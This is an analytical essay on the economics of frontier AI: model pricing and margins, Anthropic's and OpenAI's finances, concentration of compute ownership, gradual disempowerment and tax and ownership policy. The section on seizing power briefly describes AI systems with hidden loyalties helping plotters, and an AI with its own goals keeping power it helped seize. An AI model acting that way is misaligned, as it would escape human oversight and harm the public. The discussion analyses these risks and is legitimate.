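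Meta's autumn releases show how large the price differences can be. In *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026), Artificial Analysis found that Ember, which scores 36, costs about a fiftieth as much per task as Meta's Muse Wonder, which scores 44. Ember puts downward pressure on the price of the tasks it can do, but it cannot replace Fable 5.2, which scores 65, on the hardest tasks.

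Anthropic's sales suggest that it has cut prices only modestly. Nolan reports that new model versions and contract discounts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Without those cuts, third-quarter revenue would have been about $17.6 billion instead of $17 billion, so they lowered the average price by a little over 3%. At that pace, prices would fall by about 13% a year, compared with the 94% annual decline in the lowest price for a fixed level of performance. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because the $600 million leaves out improvements in quality and savings by customers who moved to smaller models. But Anthropic's price cuts were clearly smaller than one would expect from a seller of an interchangeable product.

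Customers may react more strongly to a drop in relative quality than to a high price. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from about 144% to 47% in the third quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes this mainly to a period when Anthropic's models were less impressive in practice than those of rivals. If he is right, customers switch readily enough to make a lead in quality valuable, and they mostly switch to better models rather than cheaper ones. A shortage of computing power could also have limited Anthropic's sales.

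### Whether the leaders could pull away

Training costs favor large developers. Suppose two companies each spend $10 billion training a model. If one has 100 million customers and the other has 25 million, training costs $100 per customer at the first and $400 at the second. The first company can charge less and still have more money for its next model. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) describe competition among developers as fierce, but say economies of scale and scope could concentrate the market later. They worry that one company could come to dominate the market, and that companies that own both models and the inputs other developers need could use their control of those inputs to weaken rivals.

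Bontadini and colleagues note that a few companies already make most of the world's investment in large general-purpose models and the private data used to train them. If each new generation costs several times as much to train, fewer companies will be able to afford it, even if the remaining ones keep overtaking one another.

Incumbents also learn from their users. A company with millions of programmers as customers can see where its model fails and which corrections people accept, and can use this to train the next version if its contracts allow. So far, this has not been enough to keep rivals out. Programmers on OpenRouter favored Anthropic until xAI released its coding model, even though xAI had far less experience with programmers.

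Using AI to do AI research could be a bigger advantage. Mowshowitz describes "closing the loop", in which AI builds better AI, as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. Suppose one developer is six months ahead of another and its models double the speed of its research. Over the next year, it makes two years' worth of progress at the old speed while its rival makes one, so its lead grows from six months' worth of progress to eighteen.

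If both companies' research speeds up equally, the rival can instead close the original gap in three months rather than six, which gives the leader less time to earn back its training costs. Much depends on whether the leader sells its best model, because rivals that buy access can use it for their own research. Keeping the model private protects the leader's advantage but gives up revenue. Bontadini and colleagues compare the use of AI to build AI to a flywheel that keeps lowering the price of AI. That would help customers even if it concentrated the industry, provided at least two developers kept up.

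### The claim that models hold the lasting rent

Restrepo's economy has no separate model owners, so all the income that workers do not earn goes to the owners of compute. By contrast, in Wossnig's *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), the owner of the AI model and its intellectual property earns a lasting rent through a license fee. Robots earn only a competitive return because companies can always build more of them.

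Wossnig sets this rent at about an eighth of total output. For the United States, that would be about $3.9 trillion a year, more than 50 times Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace. He considers an eighth conservative because AI owners may gain pricing power as the technology becomes essential, and because AI may take over whole jobs instead of assisting people with them. In versions where the rent grows with automation, it reaches about a quarter of output, or almost half in the extreme case.

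His main interest is how to tax the rent. If a British company uses an American model, the license fee leaves the country, and taxes on robots, computing or corporate profits mostly fail to capture it. A tax on the AI company's British revenue or on the outgoing payment would capture it. In the simulations, foreign owners also use their income to gradually buy up the capital stock, eventually owning about 70% of it when the rent is an eighth of output and almost all of it when the rent is larger.

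These results assume that the rent exists, so they are not evidence that model owners will be able to charge it. Copying a trained model costs almost nothing, while building another data center takes billions of dollars and a lot of electricity. Model owners depend on secrecy, the law and a lead over their rivals to keep their product scarce. If open-source models always match the best models a few months later, the lasting rent can be no more than what customers will pay to have that quality a few months earlier. Wossnig's argument is strongest if one developer pulls far ahead, or if computing becomes so plentiful that it earns only an ordinary return while models remain hard to match.

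### Anthropic's margin before and after training

Anthropic's recent accounts make it possible to check how far its prices are from running cost:

| 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | −$1.7 billion |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | +$1.0 billion |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | −$0.6 billion |

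The first-quarter revenue comes from investor documents that Fortune (2026) described in August. The compute figures for the second and third quarters follow from Sacra's calculation that revenue was 2.08 times the cost of compute and infrastructure in the second quarter and 1.72 times in the third. The other first-quarter figures are the totals for longer periods minus the later quarters.

As Sacra points out, this ratio is not a margin on running models, because the compute bill also covers other uses such as training. But it does set a lower limit. Even if Anthropic had used all of its third-quarter compute to answer customers, it would have charged 1.72 times what that compute cost, a margin of 42%. The real margin depends on how much went to running models:

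| Share of compute used to run models | Cost in the third quarter | Margin on running models |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $3.0 billion | 83% |
| 50% | $4.9 billion | 71% |
| 70% | $6.9 billion | 59% |

These margins leave out smaller costs such as customer support. They also count the cost of serving free users, so the margin on paying customers is higher. *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* (Palazzolo) cites an 85% margin from Anthropic's prospectus. That margin allows for only 15 cents of costs per dollar of revenue, but the whole compute bill was 48 to 58 cents in the two most recent quarters. The 85% figure must therefore leave out at least two-thirds of that bill, presumably including training.

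All of these figures are above the 33% margin implied by Korinek and McKelvey's assumption that AI services sell for 1.5 times their computing cost. The research they cite found that AI companies' margins on running models were positive but modest. Anthropic's margins may be unusually high because so much of its revenue comes from businesses with valuable uses for its models. According to Sacra, about 11,900 customers that each spent at least $100,000 over the past year provided 74% of its revenue, an average of $2.2 million each.

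Anthropic's models were not a commodity in 2026 by the price test. Yet the company had an operating loss in the third quarter. MarketWatch reports that Anthropic blamed $5 billion of compute bought under short-term agreements and $2 billion of noncash charges for a program that matches employees' donations. Without those charges, it would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

The expensive compute matters more for how model owners and compute owners divide income. Anthropic says that short-term compute costs significantly more than compute bought under long contracts. If the shortage accounted for even an eighth of that $5 billion, the extra cost exceeded the company's operating loss. Between the second and third quarters, Anthropic's revenue grew by about $5.4 billion and its compute bill by about $4.3 billion, so roughly 80 cents of every additional dollar from customers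 went to compute and infrastructure. Some of that paid for training future models, and some was scarcity rent for compute owners.

### When a loss is an investment

A developer can lose money even if each of its models is profitable. Suppose it spends $1 billion training a model, which earns $2 billion above its running costs the following year. The model has made a profit of $1 billion. But if the developer spends $4 billion training its next model that same year, it reports a loss of $2 billion for the year.

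Leaked figures suggest that Anthropic was in a similar position in 2025, though its models had not yet earned back its spending. *Private Company Research Note*, an anonymous compilation whose figures need a better source, gives a gross margin of 40% and training costs of $4.1 billion. Anthropic's revenue that year was roughly $4.6 billion, so that margin would have left about $1.8 billion, less than half of its training costs.

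An AI developer can cut training to make a profit only if its existing models stay competitive. The leading model on OpenRouter usually loses its position within a few months, so a developer that stopped training would soon have to cut its prices or lose customers. Much of its training budget is therefore closer to the cost of replacing worn-out machines than of expanding a factory, although investors often treat it as growth spending. As with chips, model owners' gross share of income could become large while their net share stays small.

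A lasting lead would change this quickly. If a developer needed a major new model only every two years instead of every year, its annual training bill would halve, and most of the saving would be profit.

### OpenAI's losses

OpenAI lost far more than Anthropic in 2025. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, says that Ed Zitron's reporting made OpenAI's audited accounts public and that the *Financial Times* verified them. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, or $2.60 for every dollar of revenue, which left an operating loss of $20.92 billion.

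Nearly $17 billion of the $34 billion, close to half, went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute. That is more than OpenAI's revenue, so OpenAI in effect passed on everything its customers paid to a company that owns data centers, and investors covered most of the rest. Some of the money may have been for things other than compute, and Microsoft had its own costs, so this does not show how much profit Microsoft made.

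Anthropic also appears to have spent more than $2 for every dollar of revenue in 2025, based on a leaked loss of $5.2 billion before interest, taxes and depreciation. In the first nine months of 2026, it spent $1.04 per dollar of revenue. A model owner can therefore approach break-even quickly when sales surge, but OpenAI's 2025 accounts are too old to show whether it has made similar progress.

### The $895 billion in compute commitments

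By the end of September, Anthropic had committed to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that about $70 billion of that is due within 12 months, slightly more than a year of revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter pace. MarketWatch adds that a total of $447.5 billion is due before the end of 2030 and the rest by 2045.

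After the first 12 months, the payments due through 2030 average about $116 billion a year. If compute and infrastructure continued to take 58 cents of each dollar of revenue, as in the third quarter, Anthropic would need about $200 billion a year in revenue to support those payments, nearly three times its current pace. A company whose revenue has grown more than tenfold in a year could plausibly reach that, but it would be hard to do if prices collapsed.

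Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic has committed to pay billions for compute while its customers can leave at any time, which would squeeze its margins if demand slowed. Anthropic would owe these payments for years after a rival appeared, whereas ordinary fixed costs such as training would already have been spent.

The contracts also give Anthropic some of the risks and rewards of owning compute. Like other customers with old contracts, it gains if the shortage continues. But if it has agreed to pay $2 for an hour of chip time and the market price falls to $1, a rival with an equally good model and no long contracts could run its model for half as much. Anthropic might have to charge less than its contracted cost to keep its customers. The compute owners would still collect their $2 for as long as Anthropic could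 pay.

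## What each outcome means for power over advanced AI

A forecast of who will have power over advanced AI has to cover the owners' share of income, the number of owners, and who controls access to the technology. A company can collect rent on a data center for years without having any say over what its customers do there, and one that earns very little can still be able to stop everyone else from working.

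### Income, ownership and access

| Compute's share of income | Owners | Example | Who can cut off access |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Few | AI does most work, and five companies own nearly all the data centers | Any of the five, for its own customers |
| High | Many | AI does most work, and pension funds hold the data centers' shares for 100 million savers | The managers of the companies and funds |
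| Low | Few | One company makes a machine that every chip factory needs, and earns 1% of income | That company or its government |
| Low | Many | Hundreds of companies rent out near-identical chips at cost | Nobody acting alone |

A supplier that earns 1% of all income can stop production. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between its product and everything else is 0.5, as in the earlier model of weak links. If the supplier delivers half as much as before, total output falls by only 1%. Output falls by 8% if it delivers a tenth as much and by half if it delivers a hundredth, and production stops if it delivers nothing.

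In this example, the supplier could make about eight times as much money by cutting its deliveries by 90% and charging whatever buyers would then pay. Its low income may mean only that it hasn't used its power, perhaps because it fears new rivals or a government crackdown. ASML, the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, comes close to this case. It earns far less than 1% of world income.

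Governments can have power over advanced AI without earning anything from it. The United States restricts who may buy Nvidia's best chips, although Nvidia's shareholders receive the profits. Song's model links compute owners' advantages to the rent they earn, but Song acknowledges that control can matter beyond the income it brings.

Spreading the income widely doesn't spread control to the same extent. Suppose data centers earn a net 10% of US income, or about $3.1 trillion a year, and pension funds pass all of it on to 100 million savers. The savers would receive an average of $31,000 a year, which would make most of them much richer. But executives would decide which customers get computing time and what the AI may do for those customers. Fund managers, not the savers, would cast the votes that can replace the executives.

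### Who holds AI compute

Five companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google owned the most, about a quarter of the world total, equivalent to roughly 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). All Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the five. That figure excludes smuggled chips and any compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

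The companies that own the chips are often not the ones that use them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025 for research, training and running their models. The last column compares these estimates with a world total of 16 million H100 equivalents.

| Developer | Compute used, in H100 equivalents | 90% range | Share of world total |
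|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

Together, the five developers used about 38% of the world's AI compute. This fits the earlier conclusion in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that they probably used less than half. The world total is uncertain because chips take time to install. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, and the estimate of 16 million in use assumes a delay of one quarter between sale and use. If the delay was two quarters, only about 12 million were running, and the five developers used 51% of the total.

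Some of the world's remaining AI compute runs open-weight models or belongs to smaller developers, and some generates images or supports research in biology and robotics. Much of it runs the systems that select which posts and advertisements people see. Meta owned about a tenth of the world's AI compute, and outside analysts estimated in mid-2025 that its recommendation systems used about half of Meta's share.

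OpenAI and Anthropic depend on renting compute from companies that could refuse to renew their contracts. Some of these companies are also rivals, such as Google, which supplies Anthropic with chips and competes with it for customers. Long contracts limit this danger for a few years, and Epoch AI notes that both developers are reportedly interested in investing in their own compute.

### How a rising share could concentrate power

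High profits concentrate ownership of compute only if some owners earn a higher rate of return than others. Suppose one company owns 60% of all compute and another owns 40%, and both earn 20% a year and reinvest all of it. After five years, they will still own 60% and 40%. But if a better model lets the larger company earn 40% a year while the smaller one earns 20%, the larger company will own 76% after five years.

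OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the rest of the industry, though they have funded this growth more with revenue and investors' money than with profits. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2025, while the world's total tripled. Epoch AI calculates that if the two companies started with 20% of the world's compute and quadrupled it every year while the total tripled, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% within five.

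A leading AI developer can also take over a rival's machines without buying the company. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center and part of a second one for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100 equivalents, about half of what xAI was using in December 2025. A developer that has fallen behind may earn more by renting its chips to the leader than by using them itself.

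The leaders can't keep growing this way once they use most of the world's compute, because their compute can then grow only as fast as the total. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest cloud and internet companies will invest $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. To keep quadrupling the leaders' compute after that, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

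A rising share could also change whom governments depend on for tax revenue. Suppose workers in a country earn $60 billion and pay 30% of it in tax, while owners of capital earn $40 billion and pay 20%. The government collects $26 billion, 69% of it from workers. If workers' income then falls to $20 billion and owners' income rises to $80 billion, the government has to tax owners at 25% to collect the same amount, and workers pay only 23% of the total. If five AI companies earn half of all capital income, together they pay 38% of the total, and the government has to take seriously a threat by any one of them to leave the country.

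Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect such a government to pay less attention to its citizens. They point out that states have historically needed ordinary people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that this need helped bring about public education and wider political rights. Their main example of a state without this need is the rentier state, which is funded by income such as oil revenue. Such a state can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite without taxing the public, and people who pay no taxes have less reason to take part in politics.

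The comparison with oil fits some outcomes better than others. In most oil states the government controls the oil, so the income makes it more independent. A government that depends on taxes from a few private AI companies could instead become weaker, because the companies can bargain with it. Oil wealth also doesn't always undermine democracy. Norway stayed democratic, though its democratic institutions were already strong when it found oil.

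Workers' bargaining power would fall along with their share of income. The earlier example of an economy that produces only contracts shows by how much:

| What compute can do | Contracts produced | Contracts produced during a general strike |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting only | 100 | 0 |
| Drafting and negotiating, with little compute | 200 | 120 |
| Drafting and negotiating, with abundant compute | 10,000 | 9,920 |

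As long as compute can only draft contracts, a strike by the negotiators stops all production. Once compute can also negotiate, a strike reduces output by exactly the workers' share, which falls from 40% to 0.8% as compute becomes abundant. Strikers at a single company would lose their leverage even sooner if the company could rent enough compute to replace them.

Kulveit and colleagues add that the decline could start before AI can do the work. If people expect AI to take over a profession, fewer will train for it and companies will invest less in teaching it. The resulting shortage of skilled people gives companies another reason to automate.

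Consumers also have less influence if they have less to spend. Household spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, so most companies have to produce things that people want. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy that keeps growing while a rising share of its output goes into data centers and other AI operations. People might live better than they do today and still lose most of their influence over what the economy produces.

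### Seizing power without a large share of income

Governments also depend on people to enforce their orders. As Kulveit and colleagues point out, soldiers and police officers can refuse to act against the public, and a government that mistreats them risks being overthrown. AI that did their work would remove this check, and better surveillance could stop protests before they grow.

In 2025, Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, and two co-authors developed this into a warning about coups. Anyone who wants to seize power today needs the cooperation of many people, some of whom may refuse or reveal the plan. Davidson and his co-authors argue that AI could replace these people. They worry about AI systems that obey one leader instead of the law, systems with hidden loyalties, and a small group with exclusive access to the most capable models.

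None of this requires AI's owners to earn a large share of income. A government or a developer could have the only copy of a dangerous model before selling anything. The risk of a coup therefore depends mainly on access to such models, and it could be highest while AI's share of income is still low.

The plotters would also be taking a risk, because they would have to trust their AI with weapons and communications when few people could supervise it. If the AI had goals of its own, it could keep the power it had seized for them.

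### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that scenarios in which people gradually lose influence leave out organized opposition. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways one loss of influence leads to another, but none in which a loss makes people push back. He thinks fear of advanced AI could cause major social conflict before the technology arrives. People respond to what they believe is coming, much as depositors can ruin a healthy bank by rushing to withdraw their money.

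The criticism is fair about the scenario's emphasis, but Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice the problem and stop it. They doubt it because companies could use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. They cite the tobacco industry, which did this for decades. That example also supports Jedlička, since many governments eventually taxed and restricted smoking despite the industry's efforts.

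Jedlička shows that opposition is likely, but not that it would succeed. It would probably have a better chance early on. In the contract economy, workers can stop all production if they strike before AI learns to negotiate, but a strike will have little effect on production once compute is abundant.

Davidson is skeptical of gradual disempowerment for other reasons. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he objects to the assumption that handing decisions over to AI is bad, because human leaders can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and AI that reliably did what people wanted might govern better. He also asks whether society could deal with the problems as they come up. That seems plausible for taxes, which a parliament can change every year, but much less so for an army that no longer needs soldiers, since the people who control it might block reform.

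Another reply is that people could live on income from capital instead of wages and let AI manage their investments. This would protect most people only if ownership were much broader than it is now. They would also depend more on the government to enforce their property rights, because someone who loses her shares and has no prospect of earning a wage may have nothing left.

### How a falling share could spread power

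If competition drives prices down to cost, more people can afford to build and run capable AI. The earlier estimates imply that the price of the same training output fell by about 73% in 2025. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $20 million in three years. A university or a small country could then build one, and a customer cut off by one supplier could easily turn to another.

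This would spread access to older capabilities more than to the newest ones, which may keep getting more expensive to train. Cheaper computing also doesn't guarantee more owners, since the five largest owners increased their share in 2024 and 2025 as prices fell.

Dangerous capabilities would become cheaper too. Open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. If a closed model learned to help people make biological weapons, its developer could block such requests or withdraw the model. Everyone else might have only about four months to prepare before anyone with enough chips could download and run a similar open-weight model, which nobody could withdraw.

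Falling prices would let more people afford to misuse advanced AI. If the computing needed to plan a cyberattack cost $1 million and that cost fell by 94% a year, it would be $60,000 after one year and $3,600 after two. Defenders would benefit from the same price cuts, but a hospital may take longer to repair its systems than an attacker takes to find a weakness.

Lower prices could also leave developers less money for safety. The developer in the earlier example had $1 billion left after spending one cent on each of its 50 billion answers. Suppose that money also has to cover a $50 million safety team. If competition pushes the price down to 1.2 cents per answer, only $100 million is left, and the safety team uses half of it. Kulveit and colleagues expect a similar problem among companies that use AI, because those that insist on close human supervision would be slower and more expensive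 than their rivals.

High profits might not lead to more safety work. A developer that expects a lasting lead to be worth hundreds of billions of dollars has a strong reason to release its next model before it finishes testing. Rules that impose the same tests on every developer would help whether profits are high or low, because no developer could gain customers or time by skipping them.

A falling share can reduce the number of developers. Suppose each company must spend $10 billion a year to stay near the frontier, and the industry earns $60 billion a year above the cost of running its models. That income can support six companies. If price competition cuts it to $20 billion, it can support only two, and the others have to merge, leave the market or find someone to cover their losses.

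Something similar may be starting to happen. SpaceX has taken over xAI, and Epoch AI reports that SpaceX has changed its business model to rent out some of its computing capacity to customers including Anthropic and Google. Falling prices don't explain the change, since chip rents were rising in 2026. But the case shows how a company can remain an important owner of compute while a larger share of its capacity goes to training and running other companies' models.

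### Who pays a tax on AI

Governments could tax the income of AI's owners in several ways, and the company that pays the tax is often not the one that ends up poorer.

| Measure | Income it reaches | Who mainly pays |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on pure profit | Markups and scarcity rent | Owners |
| Tax on chips | All income from compute, including the ordinary return | Customers when chips are plentiful, owners during a shortage |
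| Tax on AI use | Sales of AI services | Customers under strong competition, partly model owners otherwise |
| Tax on land | Rent on scarce sites | Landowners |
| Tax on consumption | Income that people spend | Consumers |

A tax can take a share of pure profit without reducing the ordinary return if companies may deduct their investments immediately. Suppose the tax rate is 50% and investors require a 10% return. A company that invests $100 saves $50 in tax, so it puts in only $50 of its own money. If the project pays $110 a year later, the company keeps $55 after tax, which is still a 10% return on its $50. If the project pays $150, the company keeps $75. The extra $40 is pure profit, and the government effectively takes half of it.

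The drawback is that an AI developer can avoid the tax for years by investing everything it earns in chips and training, while pulling further ahead of its rivals. The tax can share out the gains later, but it does little to stop a developer from using its profits to extend its lead.

The effect of a tax on chips depends on whether there is a shortage. In the earlier example, a $30,000 chip has to earn $15,000 a year to cover its costs. If the government charges $5,000 a year for each chip, investors will stop buying chips until the rent rises to $20,000, so customers eventually pay the tax. But if a shortage has pushed the rent to $25,000 and nobody can build more capacity, the rent stays there and owners pay the $5,000 out of their scarcity rent.

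A tax on each token would be hard to set at the right level. If the price per token keeps falling by about 97% a year, a fixed tax that starts at 1% of the price would be about 35% of the price after a year and more than ten times the price after two. Wossnig describes another objection, that developers decide how to divide text into tokens and could count fewer of them.

A levy set as a percentage of revenue avoids both problems. Wossnig reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested 3%. That levy would have raised about $510 million from the company's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion. Anthropic had an operating loss that quarter, so a tax on profit might have raised nothing. But Anthropic might have passed part of the levy on to its customers.

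### Whether to tax hardware or models

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares these and other measures in a single framework. In this framework, production needs both physical capital, such as chips and robots, and thinking, which people or AI software can supply. Neither can make up for a lack of the other. Once AI can do all essential thinking, developers can copy the software onto every available machine, so machines become the scarce input. Their share of income rises toward 100%, while the shares of software and labor fall toward zero.

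In this framework, a tax on AI software might at first reduce inequality more than a tax on capital, because fewer people own AI companies than own capital in general. In the long run, however, there is almost no software income left to tax. Growiec and colleagues therefore favor taxing capital, including compute and robots, and paying out the proceeds as a universal basic income.

Wossnig instead recommends a levy on AI revenue, because in his model the lasting rent goes to model owners. In his simulations of a country that imports its AI, a 10% levy raises 3.7% of output, compared with 1.5% from a 15% tax on income from robots. The levy also reduces the share of the country's capital that ends up foreign-owned from 69% to 51%.

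Each result follows largely from assumptions about models. Growiec and colleagues leave markups out of their framework, so it cannot show whether a dominant developer could keep charging for software that costs nothing to copy. Wossnig assumes that a dominant developer could. A government that doesn't know whether models will become a commodity could tax capital income in general, which would reach owners of both compute and models as long as they lived in the country.

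For a country that owns its AI, Wossnig recommends ordinary taxes on wealth, dividends and capital gains, along with competition policy. In his simulations, domestic ownership of the rent raises the Gini coefficient of wealth from about 0.54 to 0.60, on a scale from 0 (complete equality) to 1 (one person owns everything). A 5% wealth tax roughly reverses the increase. The richest 1% don't increase their share of wealth, but only because the model divides the rent in proportion to people's total shareholdings. Founders who own large stakes in a single AI company could gain much more.

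Capital is also easier to move abroad than workers, so a high tax in one country may drive investment to another. Growiec and colleagues think international cooperation is necessary in many cases. Land is an exception, because nobody can move it or make less of it in response to a tax. A land tax would collect little from AI's owners today, but it would take a larger share of their income if good sites for data centers became the main bottleneck.

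A consumption tax has a different weakness in that it would limit owners' personal spending more than their power. Growiec and colleagues cite work suggesting that such a tax could be the main source of money for redistribution while labor's share falls, because a constant rate does not discourage saving. But an owner who spends $1 million a year on themselves and puts $1 billion into new data centers would pay the tax only on the $1 million.

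### When public ownership helps

Under universal basic capital, everyone receives a share of the income from capital instead of a fixed payment, so payments grow along with capital income. Growiec and colleagues prefer it to a universal basic income in one respect, because it changes who owns the assets. A fixed payment would lose half its value relative to average income in about seven years if average income grew by 10% a year, and owners of capital would have a reason to lobby against raising it.

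The public gains little if it pays the full market price for assets that earn only an ordinary return. Suppose the US government borrows $1 trillion at 4% to buy chips that return 10% a year after depreciation. It gains $60 billion a year, or about $180 per person, and taxpayers bear the risk. If chip prices fall by 40% in a year instead of the expected 30%, the return is zero and the government loses the $40 billion it owes in interest.

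Buying shares in a successful AI company doesn't solve this, because the share price already reflects the profits investors expect. The public comes out ahead if profits are higher than expected, or if it gets the shares for less than they are worth. Growiec and colleagues describe a proposal of this second kind, which would require large firms to transfer part of their stock to a public fund. The transfer works like a one-time tax on the current owners, and it provides lasting income only if the companies stay profitable.

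Growiec and colleagues also stress that people must not be able to sell their stakes. Otherwise, those who needed cash would sell to the rich, and ownership would become concentrated again. But a ban on sales does not settle who votes the shares. If a government agency does, the public receives the income while a few officials gain influence over the country's most important companies. That could pose a greater risk of a coup than having several private owners who disagree with one another.

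Under another proposal, governments would cap the total number of chips and robots, sell permits to build them, and pay the proceeds to citizens as a dividend. Growiec and colleagues treat this as equivalent to a tax on capital combined with a basic income, but note that it would be harder to evade because companies pay before they build.

But the cap also makes compute scarce, so anyone who already owns chips can charge more for them. If the rent on the $30,000 chip rose from $15,000 to $25,000, a company that bought its chips before the cap would keep the extra $10,000 on each one. To collect that money for the public, the government would have to require permits for existing machines as well.

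### What competition law can change

Competition law can reduce a markup, but it can't add computing capacity. Suppose one company owns data centers that can do 100 jobs a day, and buyers will pay $10 per job. If a court splits it into ten companies that can each do ten jobs a day, total capacity is still 100 jobs, and the price is still $10. The price would fall only if the original company had been leaving machines idle to keep it high. Otherwise, reducing the rent that owners earn from scarce capacity requires more chips, electricity or grid connections.

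Nvidia's profits are a more promising target for regulators, because the company charges about four times what its chips cost to make. Making it easier for customers to switch to rival chips could reduce that markup, but during a shortage, the cloud companies that buy the chips would keep much of the saving.

Splitting up an owner of scarce compute can still affect power over advanced AI, even if it doesn't lower prices. If a data center company were split into ten, a developer refused by one could try the other nine. For the same reason, regulators might block a merger between two cloud companies even if it wouldn't affect rents, or stop a company that owns both chips and models from denying compute to a rival developer.

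Governments could also distribute access directly. Song compares selling a scarce public resource with giving people points they can spend on it but not trade. With equal points, a rich company could not outbid everyone else for time on a public computing cluster. But a researcher with little use for her points could not sell them to someone who needed them more, so some computing time would go to less valuable work. Whoever ran the cluster would also have to decide which uses to allow.
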